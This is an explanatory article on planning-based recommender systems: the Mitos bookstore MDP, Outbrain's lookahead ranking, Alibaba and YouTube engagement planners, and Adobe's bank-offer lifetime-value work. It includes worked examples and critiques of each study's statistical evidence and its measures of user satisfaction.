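$$\pi_{i+1}(s)=\arg\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_i(s')\Big]$$

The method stops when the improvement step no longer changes the policy. Each round improves the policy or leaves it unchanged, and there are finitely many policies, so the method ends at an optimal one.

In the photo-editing example, the first round switches the service from the clip to the tutorial. In the second round, the tutorial policy is worth 3.93, while going back to the clip for one visit would be worth only 0.30 + 0.9 × 3.93 = 3.84, so the method stops.

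The bookstore's planning problem was too large to solve exactly, and the main shortcut was to leave out every sequence that did not occur in the training data. If the calculation needed the value of a missing state, it used the immediate profit on the last book and ignored any later profit, which shortened the planning horizon wherever the data ran out. The designers admit that this would be risky in a general MDP, but argue that here customers rarely end up in a missing state, and that profits are similar enough across states that there are no "hidden treasures" to miss.

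Planning was also easier because customers seldom return to an earlier point in a sequence of purchases. Someone who has bought part two of a novel does not go back to part one, and the system can filter out books she already owns. Policy iteration could therefore work backwards from the values of later purchases to those of earlier ones, and it finished after a few rounds. Building the model for a catalogue of 15,231 items took 112 seconds, against nearly an hour for Microsoft's tool. Because the system looked up precomputed recommendations, it could also serve about 250 a second, compared with 23 for Microsoft's tool, though it needed nearly three times the memory.

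### Choosing three books at once

Mitos showed three books at a time, and a catalogue of 15,000 items contains about 560 billion different sets of three. To avoid comparing them all, Shani and colleagues assumed that the chance of buying a book depends on the customer's state and on whether the book is in the list, but not on what else is in the list. Each book then has a score of its own:

$$\Delta(s,r)=\big[P(r\mid s,\text{shown})-P(r\mid s,\text{not shown})\big]\,V(s\cdot r)$$

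Here $s\cdot r$ is the state of the customer after she has bought $r$, and its value includes the profit on $r$ as well as the discounted profit on whatever she buys later. The value of showing a whole list $L$ is

$$R(s)+\gamma\Big[\sum_{r}P(r\mid s,\text{not shown})\,V(s\cdot r)+\sum_{r\in L}\Delta(s,r)\Big]$$

Only the last sum depends on the list. If a book in the list has a lower score than one outside it, swapping the two raises the total, so the best list of three consists of the three books with the highest scores.

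The table shows four invented books, with profits in shekels:

| Book | Chance if not shown | Chance if shown | Profit now | Discounted later profit | Score Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestseller | 0.100 | 0.102 | 20 | 5 | 0.05 |
| First volume of a trilogy | 0.020 | 0.060 | 12 | 18 | 1.20 |
| Stand-alone novel | 0.030 | 0.060 | 15 | 2 | 0.51 |
| Art book | 0.001 | 0.006 | 60 | 4 | 0.32 |

A system that recommends the most likely purchase puts the bestseller first, but here the MDP ranks it last. The MDP ranks the trilogy first, partly because of the later volumes but mainly because showing it increases sales so much. Even with the later profits set to zero, the trilogy would score 0.48 and still easily beat the bestseller. So an MDP can rank books differently from a predictive model for reasons unrelated to future profits.

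The independence assumption is convenient but probably false. Shani and colleagues point out that a longer list is likely to reduce the chance of each book in it. They also imagine a customer who wants an inexpensive cookbook and sees one at a reasonable price among several very expensive ones, which make it look like a bargain. (Later systems for lists of videos had to model how the items compete for attention.)

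Customers also saw a somewhat different list from the one calculated. The planner always put its best book first, but to explore, it drew the second and third at random, giving more valuable books better odds.

### A small gain in simulation

After the system had run for almost a year, the designers used the updated MDP to simulate customers and compared four ways of recommending:

| Policy | Recommends the books with the highest | Average discounted profit (shekels) |
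|---|---|---|
| Optimal | long-run profit according to the MDP | 118.5 |
| Most likely | chance of being bought next | 117.0 |
| Greedy | chance of being bought next × profit | 116.1 |
| Lift | chance for this customer ÷ chance in general | 112.8 |

Full planning beat the simplest policy by 1.3%. Although their paper argues for MDPs, Shani and colleagues concluded that "one can use the predictive model alone with very good results".

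Even the 1.3% comes from a test that favoured the planner. The simulated customers followed the same probabilities that the planner had used to compute its policy, so the optimal policy was bound to win, apart from sampling noise and approximations. With real customers, those probabilities would be somewhat wrong and the planner would lose some of its advantage. The results come from 10,000 simulated sessions per policy and have no margins of error. If profits varied by around 100 shekels from session to session, which is only a guess, chance could easily produce a gap of 1.5 shekels. Chance might also explain why the greedy policy, which takes profit into account, did worse than the one that ignores it.

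On the other hand, the simulation left planning little room to help. It drew the length of each session from the shop's records, so no policy could make simulated customers shop for longer. Real customers also put an average of only 1.97 items in their carts. A recommender that makes its first suggestion after the first item therefore has about one more purchase to influence, and usually no later purchase to plan for.

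### A large and uncertain gain in the shop

In the live test, customers got recommendations from either the MDP or the predictive model, depending on a random number attached to their cart. The designers left out the first purchase of each session, since the customer had made it before seeing any recommendations in the cart. On the remaining purchases, average profit per session was 28% higher in the MDP group.

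To check whether the MDP group's higher profit could be luck, the researchers randomly shuffled the session profits between the two groups 10,000 times. In 8% of the shuffles, the MDP group came out ahead by at least as much as it had in the experiment. They describe the result as statistically significant at p = 0.08, but the usual threshold is 0.05. Their test was also one-tailed, meaning it counted only differences in the direction they had expected. A test that counted differences in either direction would give roughly 0.16.

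The p-value also gives a rough idea of how precise the 28% is. If the usual bell-curve approximation holds, the standard error is about 20 percentage points, and the 95% range runs from a loss of 11% to a gain of 67%. The 1.3% from the simulation is well inside that range, so the two results don't conflict. The live test was too small to distinguish a small gain from a large one.

Results from other shops suggest that Mitos's true gain was lower than 28%. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Jugovac, 2019) reviewed published field tests and found that recommenders typically raise sales by 1% to 5% where researchers measured sales directly. Part of the difference is that Mitos's figure excludes first purchases, which made up about half of all purchases. If first purchases were equally profitable in both groups, the overall gain was around 13%, which is still well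 above the usual range.

The measured changes in purchases and prices also don't fully explain the gain. Customers in the MDP group bought 6.8% more items per session (p = 0.15), at prices that were 4% higher on average (p = 0.04). Together these make about 11%. If the 6.8% includes first purchases, which the recommendations could not affect, later purchases rose by about 14%, and the combined effect is about 19%. The rest could come from higher profit margins on expensive books, or from a few customers with very large orders. The shop's owners asked the designers not to publish the actual profits, so there is no way to check.

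The design was also flawed because both models learned from the purchases of both groups. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) simulated competing recommenders that shared data in this way. In the worst cases, sharing exaggerated how often people took up an algorithm's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten. They also found signs of the problem in a real test that promoted newly published content in some countries. Other countries with similar tastes also began to see more of that content, because the system had learned from the first group which new items people liked.

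The bias can go either way. At Mitos, the predictive model learned from purchases without recording which ones followed a recommendation, so it would have started to predict more purchases of the books that the planner promoted. This would have made the two systems more similar and hidden some of the planner's advantage. But the planner could also learn from the other group what people buy when it does not recommend a book, which would have made it look better than it would have been on its own.

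Finally, even if the 28% were exactly right, it would not measure the benefit of looking ahead, because the MDP differed from the predictive model in three ways: it took account of profit, it favoured books whose sales depend on a recommendation, and it counted later purchases. A third group given recommendations from an MDP with γ = 0 would have separated the effect of counting later purchases from the other two, but the test did not include one. Shani and colleagues don't report which γ they used. They say they discounted mostly for mathematical convenience, and they counted each purchase as one step, however much time had passed since the previous one.

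### A week without recommendations

The shop's owners refused to show recommendations to only some customers, but they agreed to switch them off for everybody from 19 to 26 March 2003. Shani and colleagues compared those days with 27 March to 3 April, when the recommendations were back. Average profit per session was 17% lower without recommendations, with a reported p-value of 0.0. Chance differences between customers can hardly explain the drop, but the two weeks may have differed for other reasons. Shani and colleagues mention seasonal effects and special events as possibilities.

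They don't mention that the invasion of Iraq began during the week without recommendations. On 20 March Israelis were carrying gas masks to work and school in case of a missile attack (Ironton Tribune, *Israelis on guard for chemical attacks*, 2003). The alert lasted until mid-April, so it covered both weeks, and most people more or less kept to their routines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israelis Breathe Easier as Security Alert Is Lifted*.

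It's hard to say which of the two weeks this favoured. Al Bawaba's *Leading Israeli retailer records revenue drop as national consumptions drops by 2.5%* (2003) reports that sales at a large supermarket chain were particularly low in the last few days of March, when Mitos had its recommendations back. If book sales followed the same pattern, the recommendations were worth more than 17%. But Passover began on 17 April that year and its shopping season fell entirely in April, so the first days of the season may have raised sales in the same week. Grocery sales are also not a very good guide to book sales.

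The comparison measures the benefit of having recommendations at all, so it is not evidence that planned recommendations are better than predicted ones.

### Profit for the shop

The Mitos system planned further ahead than a bandit, but its states contained only the last three items, and the test measured profit within a single visit. If a customer discovered mythology through a recommendation and came back for more a month later, the later purchases would not have counted toward the gain measured for the first visit. Jannach and Jugovac give a reason to think such effects can be large. At one online grocer, purchases made directly from the recommendations added only 0.3% to revenue, but sales in one category rose by up to 26%, partly because the recommendations prompted people to buy other things.

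Shani and colleagues also worried that a system that favours high lift might keep suggesting books that few people want, until customers stop looking at the suggestions. Google found the same kind of learning with ads. The MDP could not account for this, since its states recorded customers' purchases but not their trust in the recommendations. Shani and colleagues suggested adding a reward for each accepted recommendation, or leaving out books with a very low chance of a sale, but they did not find either necessary at Mitos.

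The system maximised the shop's net profit. *Economic Recommender Systems* (2023), a review of recommenders with business goals, notes that the most profitable items for a company can differ from the most relevant ones for a customer. Prices may have been higher in the MDP group because customers found better books and were glad to pay for them, or because the shop steered them towards expensive books that they liked no better. The test recorded no ratings that could show which explanation was right.

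Mitos could have kept the same states and algorithm but replaced profit with the rating each reader later gave the book. The planner would have looked just as far ahead, but it might have recommended different books.

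## News links and YouTube queues: planning within one visit

Customers at Mitos put about two books in a cart, so planning ahead could influence few purchases. A planner can influence more choices on news and video sites, because each click opens a page with new recommendations. Outbrain, a company that places links to further reading at the bottom of articles on sites such as CNN's, earns a fee when readers click its sponsored links. In *Optimization in Online Content Recommendation Services*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) studied Outbrain's records of clicks between articles on the same site and found that 15% to 30% of them came after the reader's first click. Yet Outbrain's algorithms ranked articles by CTR, which doesn't measure what a reader does after arriving.

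### Clickability and engageability

Besbes and colleagues gave each article two scores. Its clickability measures how likely people are to click on it when it appears as a recommendation. Its engageability measures how likely they are to click onward once they are reading it. If a reader of article $x$ sees a list $A$ of links, the chance that she clicks on $y$ is

$$P(y\mid x,A)=\frac{w_{xy}}{1+\sum_{z\in A}w_{xz}},\qquad w_{xy}=\exp(e_x+c_y+\text{other terms})$$

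where $e_x$ is the engageability of the article she is reading and $c_y$ is the clickability of the one on offer. The 1 in the denominator stands for clicking on nothing. The other terms cover the link's position, whether the two articles share a topic, and whether the reader has used Outbrain's links before.

An article's clickability depends mainly on its headline, which is usually all readers see before clicking. Its engageability depends on the article itself, because people who enjoy it are more likely to reach the links at the bottom. Across about 5,000 articles, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.03, so a high CTR barely predicted whether readers would continue. Besbes and colleagues use the term "traffic traps" for articles with high clickability and low engageability, which a CTR ranking keeps promoting because people keep clicking on them.

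To check that engageability was real, they fitted the model to two hours of data at a time and predicted clicks in the next two hours. Given one list that got a click and one that didn't, the full model gave the clicked list the higher score 73% of the time, compared with 63% without engageability and 50% for guessing. This doesn't prove that the articles caused the difference, because some headlines may attract people who were going to read a lot anyway.

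### Looking one click further

Planning a reader's whole path is an NP-hard problem, which means that no known method solves every case quickly, and Outbrain has to answer while the page loads. Besbes and colleagues therefore proposed looking just one click past the present one. With a single link per page, their rule recommends the article $y$ with the highest value of

$$P(y\mid x)\,\big[1+\max_z P(z\mid y)\big]$$

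The 1 counts the click on $y$, and the second term is the chance of another click from there if the system then shows the best available link.

In their example, a reader will certainly click on a month-old story about a starlet's arrest, but will then leave. She will click on a report about a Saturn mission with probability 0.75, and if she does, she will certainly click on the starlet story afterwards. Ranking by CTR puts the starlet story first, which gets one click. The lookahead rule scores the starlet story at 1 × (1 + 0) = 1 and the Saturn report at 0.75 × (1 + 1) = 1.5, so it recommends the Saturn report first and gets 1.5 clicks on average.

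Besbes and colleagues proved that on larger networks of articles a CTR ranking can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best plan. For one-step lookahead they proved a guarantee, in a simplified setting with one link per page and a continuous range of articles. It collects at least this fraction of the best possible clicks:

$$e^{-2\varepsilon}\left(\frac{1+e^{-2\varepsilon}\bar p}{1+\bar p}\right)^{T-1}$$

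Here $T$ is the number of recommendations, $\bar p$ is an upper limit on the click probabilities, and $\varepsilon$ measures how sharply clickability and engageability conflict among the best articles. At $\varepsilon=0$ some article is highest on both, and the fraction is 1. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\bar p=0.1$ and five recommendations, the fraction is 77%, but with $\varepsilon=1$ it drops to 10%, so the guarantee helps little when the conflict is severe.

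Simulations based on the fitted model were more encouraging. The best plan got about 50% more clicks per visit than the short-sighted rule, and one-step lookahead captured 70% to 90% of that gain. (As in the bookstore's simulation, the planner had the advantage of knowing the probabilities that generated the clicks.)

### Ten percent more clicks at Outbrain

Comparing every pair of articles was too slow for the live system, so the pilot used a cheaper score:

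$$\text{CTR}(y)\times\big[1+\text{exit-CTR}(y)\big]$$

The exit-CTR is the share of views of an article after which the reader opened at least one more page. An article's score is its CTR multiplied by (1 + exit-CTR). An article with a CTR of 0.95% and an exit-CTR of 15% scores 1.09 and ranks above one with a CTR of 1% and an exit-CTR of 5%, which scores 1.05. Since the multiplier can't exceed 2, the score only reorders articles whose CTRs are within a factor of two of each other.

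The pilot ran on one news site for 56 hours in December 2013. Outbrain changed only one family of algorithms, which supplied about a third of the site's internal links, and used the new score for about one reader in five. After a reader clicked on a recommendation, Outbrain counted the reader's further consecutive clicks on links from that family. Clicks per visit were 9.86% higher with the new score (13,155 visits) than with the old one (58,116 visits).

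The standard error that Besbes and colleagues report implies a 95% range of roughly 1% to 18% for the gain. Lookahead probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The count also stopped when a reader clicked on any other link. Some of the gain may therefore be clicks that would otherwise have gone to links from Outbrain's other algorithms, in which case total clicks rose by less.

### A user who may leave after any item

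A reader at the bottom of an article has to click to continue, but a shopper scrolling through an app can keep going without clicking on anything. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Cumulative User Engagement in Sequential Recommendation*, describe a system, built mainly at Alibaba, for this kind of endless feed. It predicts two things about each item: the probability $c_a$ that the user clicks on it and the probability $q_a$ that she leaves after seeing it. The best expected number of clicks from step $t$ onward is then

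$$V_t=\max_a\big[c_a+(1-q_a)\,V_{t+1}\big]$$

This is the Bellman equation with the chance of staying in place of γ, and that chance depends on what the system shows.

The system solves the equation backwards, a method called dynamic programming. At the last step there is no future to protect, so it picks the item with the highest click probability. That gives the value of the last step, which it uses to choose the item before it, and so on back to the start. For example, suppose that a phone charger gets a click with probability 0.10 but makes 20% of people leave, while a lamp gets a click with probability 0.08 and makes only 5% leave. (These numbers are invented.) With four steps the calculation runs as follows:

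| Step | Clicks expected if it shows the charger | Clicks expected if it shows the lamp | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.080 | Charger |
| 3 | 0.180 | 0.175 | Charger |
| 2 | 0.244 | 0.251 | Lamp |
| 1 | 0.301 | 0.318 | Lamp |

Showing the charger every time would bring 0.295 clicks, so the plan gets about 8% more, although its CTR is 8.9% instead of 10%. The model simplifies the state to the position in the feed, so within a plan an item's probabilities don't depend on what came before it. It therefore can't represent a user who learns something or gets tired of seeing lamps. A plan can also repeat the same lamp, and Zhao and colleagues had to add a separate fix for duplicates.

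Estimating the chance that a user will leave is difficult because she sees a batch of items before leaving, and the records don't show which one made her leave. Zhao and colleagues assumed that if she continued, at least one item in the batch had appealed to her, and that if she left, none had. This assumption is crude, since people also leave when their train arrives or when they have found what they wanted.

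In offline tests without duplicates, the planner's predicted clicks over 50 steps were 3.6 times those of a greedy rule that always showed the item most likely to get a click. These tests scored the plans with the system's own predictions, which look unreliable because the average predicted chance of leaving was 0.73 per item, although the users had browsed 57 items on average.

In a week of live testing on a large shopping app, the gain was much smaller. The planner got 7.6% more clicks than the greedy rule, and users browsed 5.9% more items. Because clicks rose more than browsing, CTR went up slightly, whereas offline the planner had halved it. The trade of CTR for longer visits that the model describes therefore explains at most part of the live gain. A planner with a simpler model of leaving raised clicks by 3.7%, about half as much. Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error for any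 of these figures.

### Valuing a list of videos

YouTube's home page shows many videos at once, and the order matters too. From 1,000 candidates a system can build about 10³⁰ different ordered lists of ten. It could never try them all, and it could not learn a separate value for each. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, developed a method called SlateQ to avoid this. ("Slate" is the field's word for a list of recommendations shown together.)

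The bookstore's independence assumption would be a poor one on YouTube, where people watch one video at a time and the videos in a list compete. SlateQ makes two different assumptions. The user picks one video or none, and what happens next depends only on the video she picks, not on those she passed over. The value of a list $A$ to a user in state $s$ is then

$$Q(s,A)=\sum_{i\in A}P(i\mid s,A)\,\bar Q(s,i)$$

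where $\bar Q(s,i)$ is the long-term value of her watching video $i$. The list still affects which video she picks, through $P(i\mid s,A)$, but existing click models already predict that. The system only has to learn one long-term value per video. Each time someone watches a video, it moves its estimate towards the engagement it has just observed plus the discounted value of the next list.

The highest-scoring videos still don't always make the best list. Ie and colleagues give an example with two places to fill, where users choose in proportion to appeal. Video I has an appeal of 2 and a long-term value of 0.8. Videos J and K each have an appeal of 1 and a value of 1, and picking nothing has an appeal of 1 and a value of 0. Multiplying appeal by value ranks I first, with a score of 1.6. But the list of I and J is worth only (1.6 + 1)/4 = 0.65, because I takes clicks away from J, which has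 a higher long-term value. J and K together are worth 2/3, or about 0.67. Ie and colleagues showed how to find the exact optimum efficiently, though their live system used the simple ranking.

They first tested the method on simulated users, where each list had three places to fill from ten candidates. A learner that treated every list as a separate action got 2.2% more engagement than random lists, while SlateQ got 6.3% more and took about a sixth of the time to train. In another simulation, the version that later went live beat a short-sighted recommender by only 1.3%, while the best version beat it by 5%.

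The live experiment ran for three weeks on a small share of YouTube's users. Both groups got recommendations from neural networks with the same structure and inputs, but one group's network predicted immediate engagement and the other's predicted long-term engagement. This isolates the effect of the time horizon much better than the bookstore's test did. Users in the long-term group spent more time engaged per session. Ie and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent and significant but don't give an average. The system also counted engagement on later visits within a limited number of days, giving it less weight the more time had passed, so the gain may come partly from planning beyond a single visit.

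### YouTube's other planners

YouTube has also used reinforcement learning at an earlier stage, where several systems each nominate candidate videos for a ranking model to sort. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a nominator that chooses among millions of videos. It uses REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that directly raises the probability of recommendations that preceded high rewards, instead of estimating values and picking the highest. Because older recommenders produced the records it learns from, Chen and colleagues weight each record to correct for the difference. If the new policy would show a video twice as often as the old one did, its outcome counts double. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this the cleanest public case of its kind, but notes that the policy controlled only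 which videos entered the ranking.

A later system took over the ranking itself. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, observe that SlateQ ignored a video's position in the list, and that most work on lists gave no value to a user who left without clicking. On YouTube such a user may well come back through a search or the home page. Their system pictures the user reading down the list and, at each video, clicking, skipping or leaving. It ranks videos by

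$$\frac{p_{\text{click}}}{p_{\text{click}}+p_{\text{leave}}}\times\big(R_{\text{click}}-R_{\text{leave}}\big)$$

where $R_{\text{click}}$ and $R_{\text{leave}}$ are the expected future rewards after a click and after leaving. Like the bookstore's score, this credits a recommendation only with what it adds. Suppose $R_{\text{leave}}$ is 8. A video with a first factor of 0.5 and an $R_{\text{click}}$ of 12 scores 2.0, and one with 0.65 and 10 scores 1.3. If leaving counted as worthless, the scores would be 6.0 and 6.5, and the order would flip.

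Wu and colleagues tested that change on the page where people watch videos. When they set the value of leaving to zero, the satisfaction that YouTube credited to the page's recommendations rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across the whole platform fell by 0.46%. A system that plans well for its own page can take viewing from other pages that would have served the user better, and measuring success within one page or visit misses that loss.

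YouTube launched the system on its watch page, then on its home page and in Shorts, its short-video section. The first version improved the platform's main metric by 0.21%, and modelling how people read down the list added another 0.66%. These gains are much smaller than Outbrain's 9.86%, but they measure satisfaction across all of YouTube, while Outbrain counted clicks on some of the links on one site.

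### Longer visits and better visits

Suppose someone opens a news site to find out whether her train line is closed. If the first article has the answer, she leaves, and the article gets a low engageability score. If the answer is missing or hard to find, she clicks on another article. Lookahead would then favour the worse article. It would also favour a good article that made her curious about something else, and the two can't be told apart by the number of clicks.

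Researchers treat this problem very differently. Besbes and colleagues acknowledge that the service's objective need not match the reader's, and they leave open how to measure quality. They found a correlation of 0.28 between engageability and time spent on an article, which is some evidence that engaging articles hold people's attention, though readers may also spend longer on an article because it is confusing. Zhao and colleagues take clicks as the goal without discussing whether more clicks are better. Chen and colleagues suggest clicks and watch time as indicators of satisfaction, and Ie and colleagues argue that engagement reflects "some form of user satisfaction". SlateQ's simulation assumes this link, because better videos use up less of a user's time budget and so satisfied users stay longer, which means the simulation could not have shown a case where a longer visit was worse.

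In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) at Google later examined the assumption. They analysed more than two million survey answers in which users of a large platform rated something they had recently watched or read. Users who finished more of an item tended to rate it higher, but those who finished the same share often gave very different ratings. Only about 2% of users answer such surveys, so the researchers trained a model to predict the missing ratings. They then changed the reward of a REINFORCE nominator like Chen and colleagues'. If the predicted chance that an item would satisfy the user was below 0.75, the reward for engaging with it was zero. Otherwise, the reward was the engagement multiplied by that chance.

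This changed the recommender's measure of success but not its planning method. In a live test of more than a month, engagement that a separate model classed as satisfying rose by 0.23%, and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%. Dislikes, which the reward did not include, fell by 1.11%, making it less likely that the system had only learned to get high scores from the rating model. Wu and colleagues used a similar satisfaction measure for YouTube's ranking system, so that system's goal was no longer watch time alone.

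Many systems still infer satisfaction from behaviour, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026). The music-session planner in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) earns 1 point for a like and at most 0.1 for a track played to the end. This guards against rewarding music that merely plays in the background, but it also gives the planner little credit when a listener enjoys an album without pressing like.

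Surveys have limits too. People seem more likely to respond about items they liked. Each question also covers only one item, so a viewer could give every video four stars and still regret how long she spent watching.

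## Bank website offers: clicks per visit and clicks per visitor

A news reader may click several links in one visit, but a bank's customer may see one offer and not return until the following week, so planning for her means looking across visits. Adobe sells software that chooses which offers people see on company websites. In 2015, its researchers Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh used records from two banks to compare a short-sighted recommender with one that planned ahead (*Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees*). Which recommender did better depended on whether they divided clicks by visits or by visitors.

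### Two denominators

Clicks divided by visits is the familiar CTR. Clicks divided by visitors is what Theocharous and colleagues call lifetime value, or LTV. The two are closely related:

$$\frac{\text{clicks}}{\text{visitors}}=\frac{\text{clicks}}{\text{visits}}\times\frac{\text{visits}}{\text{visitors}}$$

Suppose a bank tries two policies on 1,000 people each. One advertises a credit card straight away. The other starts with a guide to borrowing, which few people click on but which brings some of them back, and advertises the card later. (The numbers are invented.)

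| | Card at once | Guide first |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Visits | 1,100 | 1,800 |
| Clicks | 55 | 72 |
| Clicks per visit (CTR) | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Clicks per 100 visitors (LTV) | 5.5 | 7.2 |

The second policy gets 17 more clicks from the same number of people, but its CTR is lower because those clicks took 700 more visits. An extra visit lowers the CTR whenever its chance of a click is below average, but it can never lower the number of clicks per visitor.

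Theocharous and colleagues illustrate this with a carmaker's website. Under a greedy policy, the site offers every visitor a discount immediately, and people take it or leave. Under the alternative, it first shows an attractive finance offer and a deal on servicing, and saves the discount for a later visit. In their diagram, four people under the alternative policy make 17 visits and click six times, for a CTR of 0.35 and an LTV of 1.5. Under the greedy policy, nobody returns, and both figures are 0.5.

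If two policies bring people back equally often, the formula ranks them the same way on CTR and LTV (ignoring discounting). A planner that accepts a lower CTR therefore has to make up for it with return visits, but only about 5% of visits to the banks' sites were recurring. If that means 5 visits in every 100 came from people who had been before, the average visitor made about 1.05 visits. A policy with a 5% lower CTR would then have to roughly double the number of return visits to reach the same LTV.

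### A forest for the next click and a forest for the future

The first bank's data came from a month-long campaign with seven offers and about 200,000 visits. The second bank had twelve offers and 4 million visits. On each person's first visit, the software assigned them for the rest of the campaign to either the bank's existing targeting system or a group that saw randomly chosen offers. The random group accounted for about 20,000 visits at the first bank and 250,000 at the second. The researchers trained both recommenders on data from the targeted visitors and used data from the random group to check the results.

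The short-sighted recommender used a separate random forest for each offer to predict the chance of an immediate click. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each fitted to a different random part of the data. The inputs were the visitor's location, the time of day, her past clicks, how often she had seen each offer and, where available, her age and income. The recommender showed the offer with the highest prediction 90% of the time and split the other 10% equally among the remaining offers.

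The planner used fitted Q iteration, which learns the Q-function directly from recorded visits. The policy iteration used at the bookstore needed a table of transition probabilities. Fitted Q iteration needs only examples of a visit, the offer shown, the response and the same person's next visit:

1. Start with the forests that predict immediate clicks.
2. For each recorded visit, calculate a target, $y=r+\gamma\max_a Q(s',a)$. Here $r$ is 1 if the person clicked and 0 if not, and $s'$ describes her at her next visit.
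3. Train new forests to predict these targets.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new forests.

Suppose a customer ignores a savings offer but comes back a week later, when the current forests predict a 10% chance of a click on the best available offer. With γ = 0.9, which the researchers used throughout, the target for the first visit is 0 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09, whereas the short-sighted forest's target would be 0. Each round extends the horizon by one visit, so after three rounds the forests predict discounted clicks over four visits.

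With random forests, this process doesn't converge reliably, and a later round can produce a worse policy than an earlier one. Theocharous and colleagues therefore estimated each round's performance on part of the random group and kept the best policy. They also had to discard most of the information about visitors. At the first bank, neither recommender improved on random offers until they did this, according to *Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization* (Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh, 2015). The short-sighted recommender used 20% of the features, and the planner used fewer because it had so few return visits to learn from.

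The published algorithm uses "recurrent visits" to calculate the planner's targets. If this means it left out people who never came back, the planner could learn which offers lead to later clicks among people who return, but not which offers make people return. It would then have lacked the main advantage of planning in the carmaker example.

### Estimating a new policy from old logs

A bank wants to know how well a new policy will perform before using it on customers. It can't measure this directly from its logs, because they record only how each customer responded to the offer she saw. The standard solution is importance sampling, the kind of reweighting that Chen and colleagues used to train YouTube's nominator. This method gives more weight to customers who happened to see what the new policy would have shown them.

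Take customers who each make two visits and see either a savings offer or a card offer, chosen by coin toss. The new policy shows savings with probability 0.9 on the first visit and the card with probability 0.9 on the second. A customer who saw savings and then the card gets a weight of (0.9/0.5) × (0.9/0.5) = 3.24, because that sequence is 3.24 times as likely under the new policy. With invented click counts, the four possible histories look like this:

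| Offers seen | Share of log | Weight | Clicks per 100 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings, card | 25% | 3.24 | 12 |
| Savings, savings | 25% | 0.36 | 6 |
| Card, card | 25% | 0.36 | 8 |
| Card, savings | 25% | 0.04 | 7 |

The plain average is 8.25 clicks per 100 customers, and the weighted average is 11.05. The second number is the estimate for the new policy. In general, the estimate from one customer's history is

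$$\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}r_t\Big)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_e$ is the policy under evaluation and $\pi_b$ the one that produced the log. Averaged over many customers, this is correct without any model of how people behave, as long as the old policy had some chance of showing everything the new one might show. The banks' random groups met this condition. In most of their experiments, Theocharous and colleagues used a refinement that weights each click only by the offers shown up to that point, since later offers can't have caused it. This reduces the noise and keeps the estimate correct on average.

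The ratios multiply across visits, so a few customers can get very large weights. With seven offers shown at random, a visit on which the customer saw the new policy's most likely offer gets a ratio of 0.9 ÷ (1/7) = 6.3. If this happens on five visits in a row, the weight is about 9,900, but only one five-visit customer in about 16,800 has such a history. Under the new policy, 59% of five-visit customers would have it. A log of 10,000 five-visit customers would more likely than not contain no such customer, and the estimate would usually be too low. If the log did contain one, that customer alone would count as much as 9,900 average customers.

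The bank data mostly avoided this problem because few visitors came back. For a visitor who came only once, the weight is a single ratio, as in a contextual bandit. The scarcity of return visits therefore made the policies easier to evaluate, but it also left little opportunity to plan ahead.

### Three lower bounds

An average that depends on a few very large weights is not much use without a margin of error, so the Adobe researchers calculated three kinds of lower confidence bound. A 95% lower bound should exceed the policy's true performance in at most 5% of datasets.

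The strictest is a concentration inequality, a formula that limits how far an average can stray from the truth without assuming that the data follow a bell curve. The usual formulas depend on the largest possible value, which is too large here for them to be useful. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) demonstrated this in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* using mountain car, a standard test problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. They simulated 100,000 attempts of 20 steps each, scored between 0 and 1. After weighting, the average score was 0.191 and the largest was 316, but in theory one attempt could have had a weighted score of about 2.5 billion. A textbook inequality therefore gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 for the true average score, which can't be negative.

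Their own version gave a lower bound of 0.154. It caps every weighted score at a threshold, here around 100. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound for the capped average is also a lower bound for the original average. They chose the threshold using a twentieth of the data and calculated the bound from the rest.

The second method, Student's t-test, assumes that the average of many weighted scores follows a bell curve. With $n$ customers, an average of $\hat X$ and a standard deviation of $\hat\sigma$, the bound is

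$$\hat X-\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n}\,t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}$$

where δ is the permitted error rate and $t$ is about 1.64 for a 95% bound with thousands of customers. The third method is a bootstrap. It draws new samples from the data thousands of times, with repeats allowed, to see how much the average varies, and corrects for the lopsided distribution.

In their 2020 review, Theocharous and colleagues show how often each bound failed in 100,000 simulated trials on data with a similar long tail. The concentration inequality never failed, so it was far more conservative than necessary. The t-test was too conservative with small samples, but its error rate approached the permitted 5% as the samples grew. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% throughout. They call the concentration inequality "safe" and the other two methods "semi-safe", because the t-test and bootstrap rely on reasonable but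 false assumptions and can therefore exceed the permitted error rate.

### Each learner won on its own metric

At both banks, the random forest had the better bounds for clicks per visit (CTR), which treats every visit as a separate person. Fitted Q iteration had the better bounds for clicks per visitor. Theocharous and colleagues expected this result, since each method was built to maximise the measure on which it did better. But a company that compares the two by CTR will reject fitted Q iteration even if it produces more clicks per visitor.

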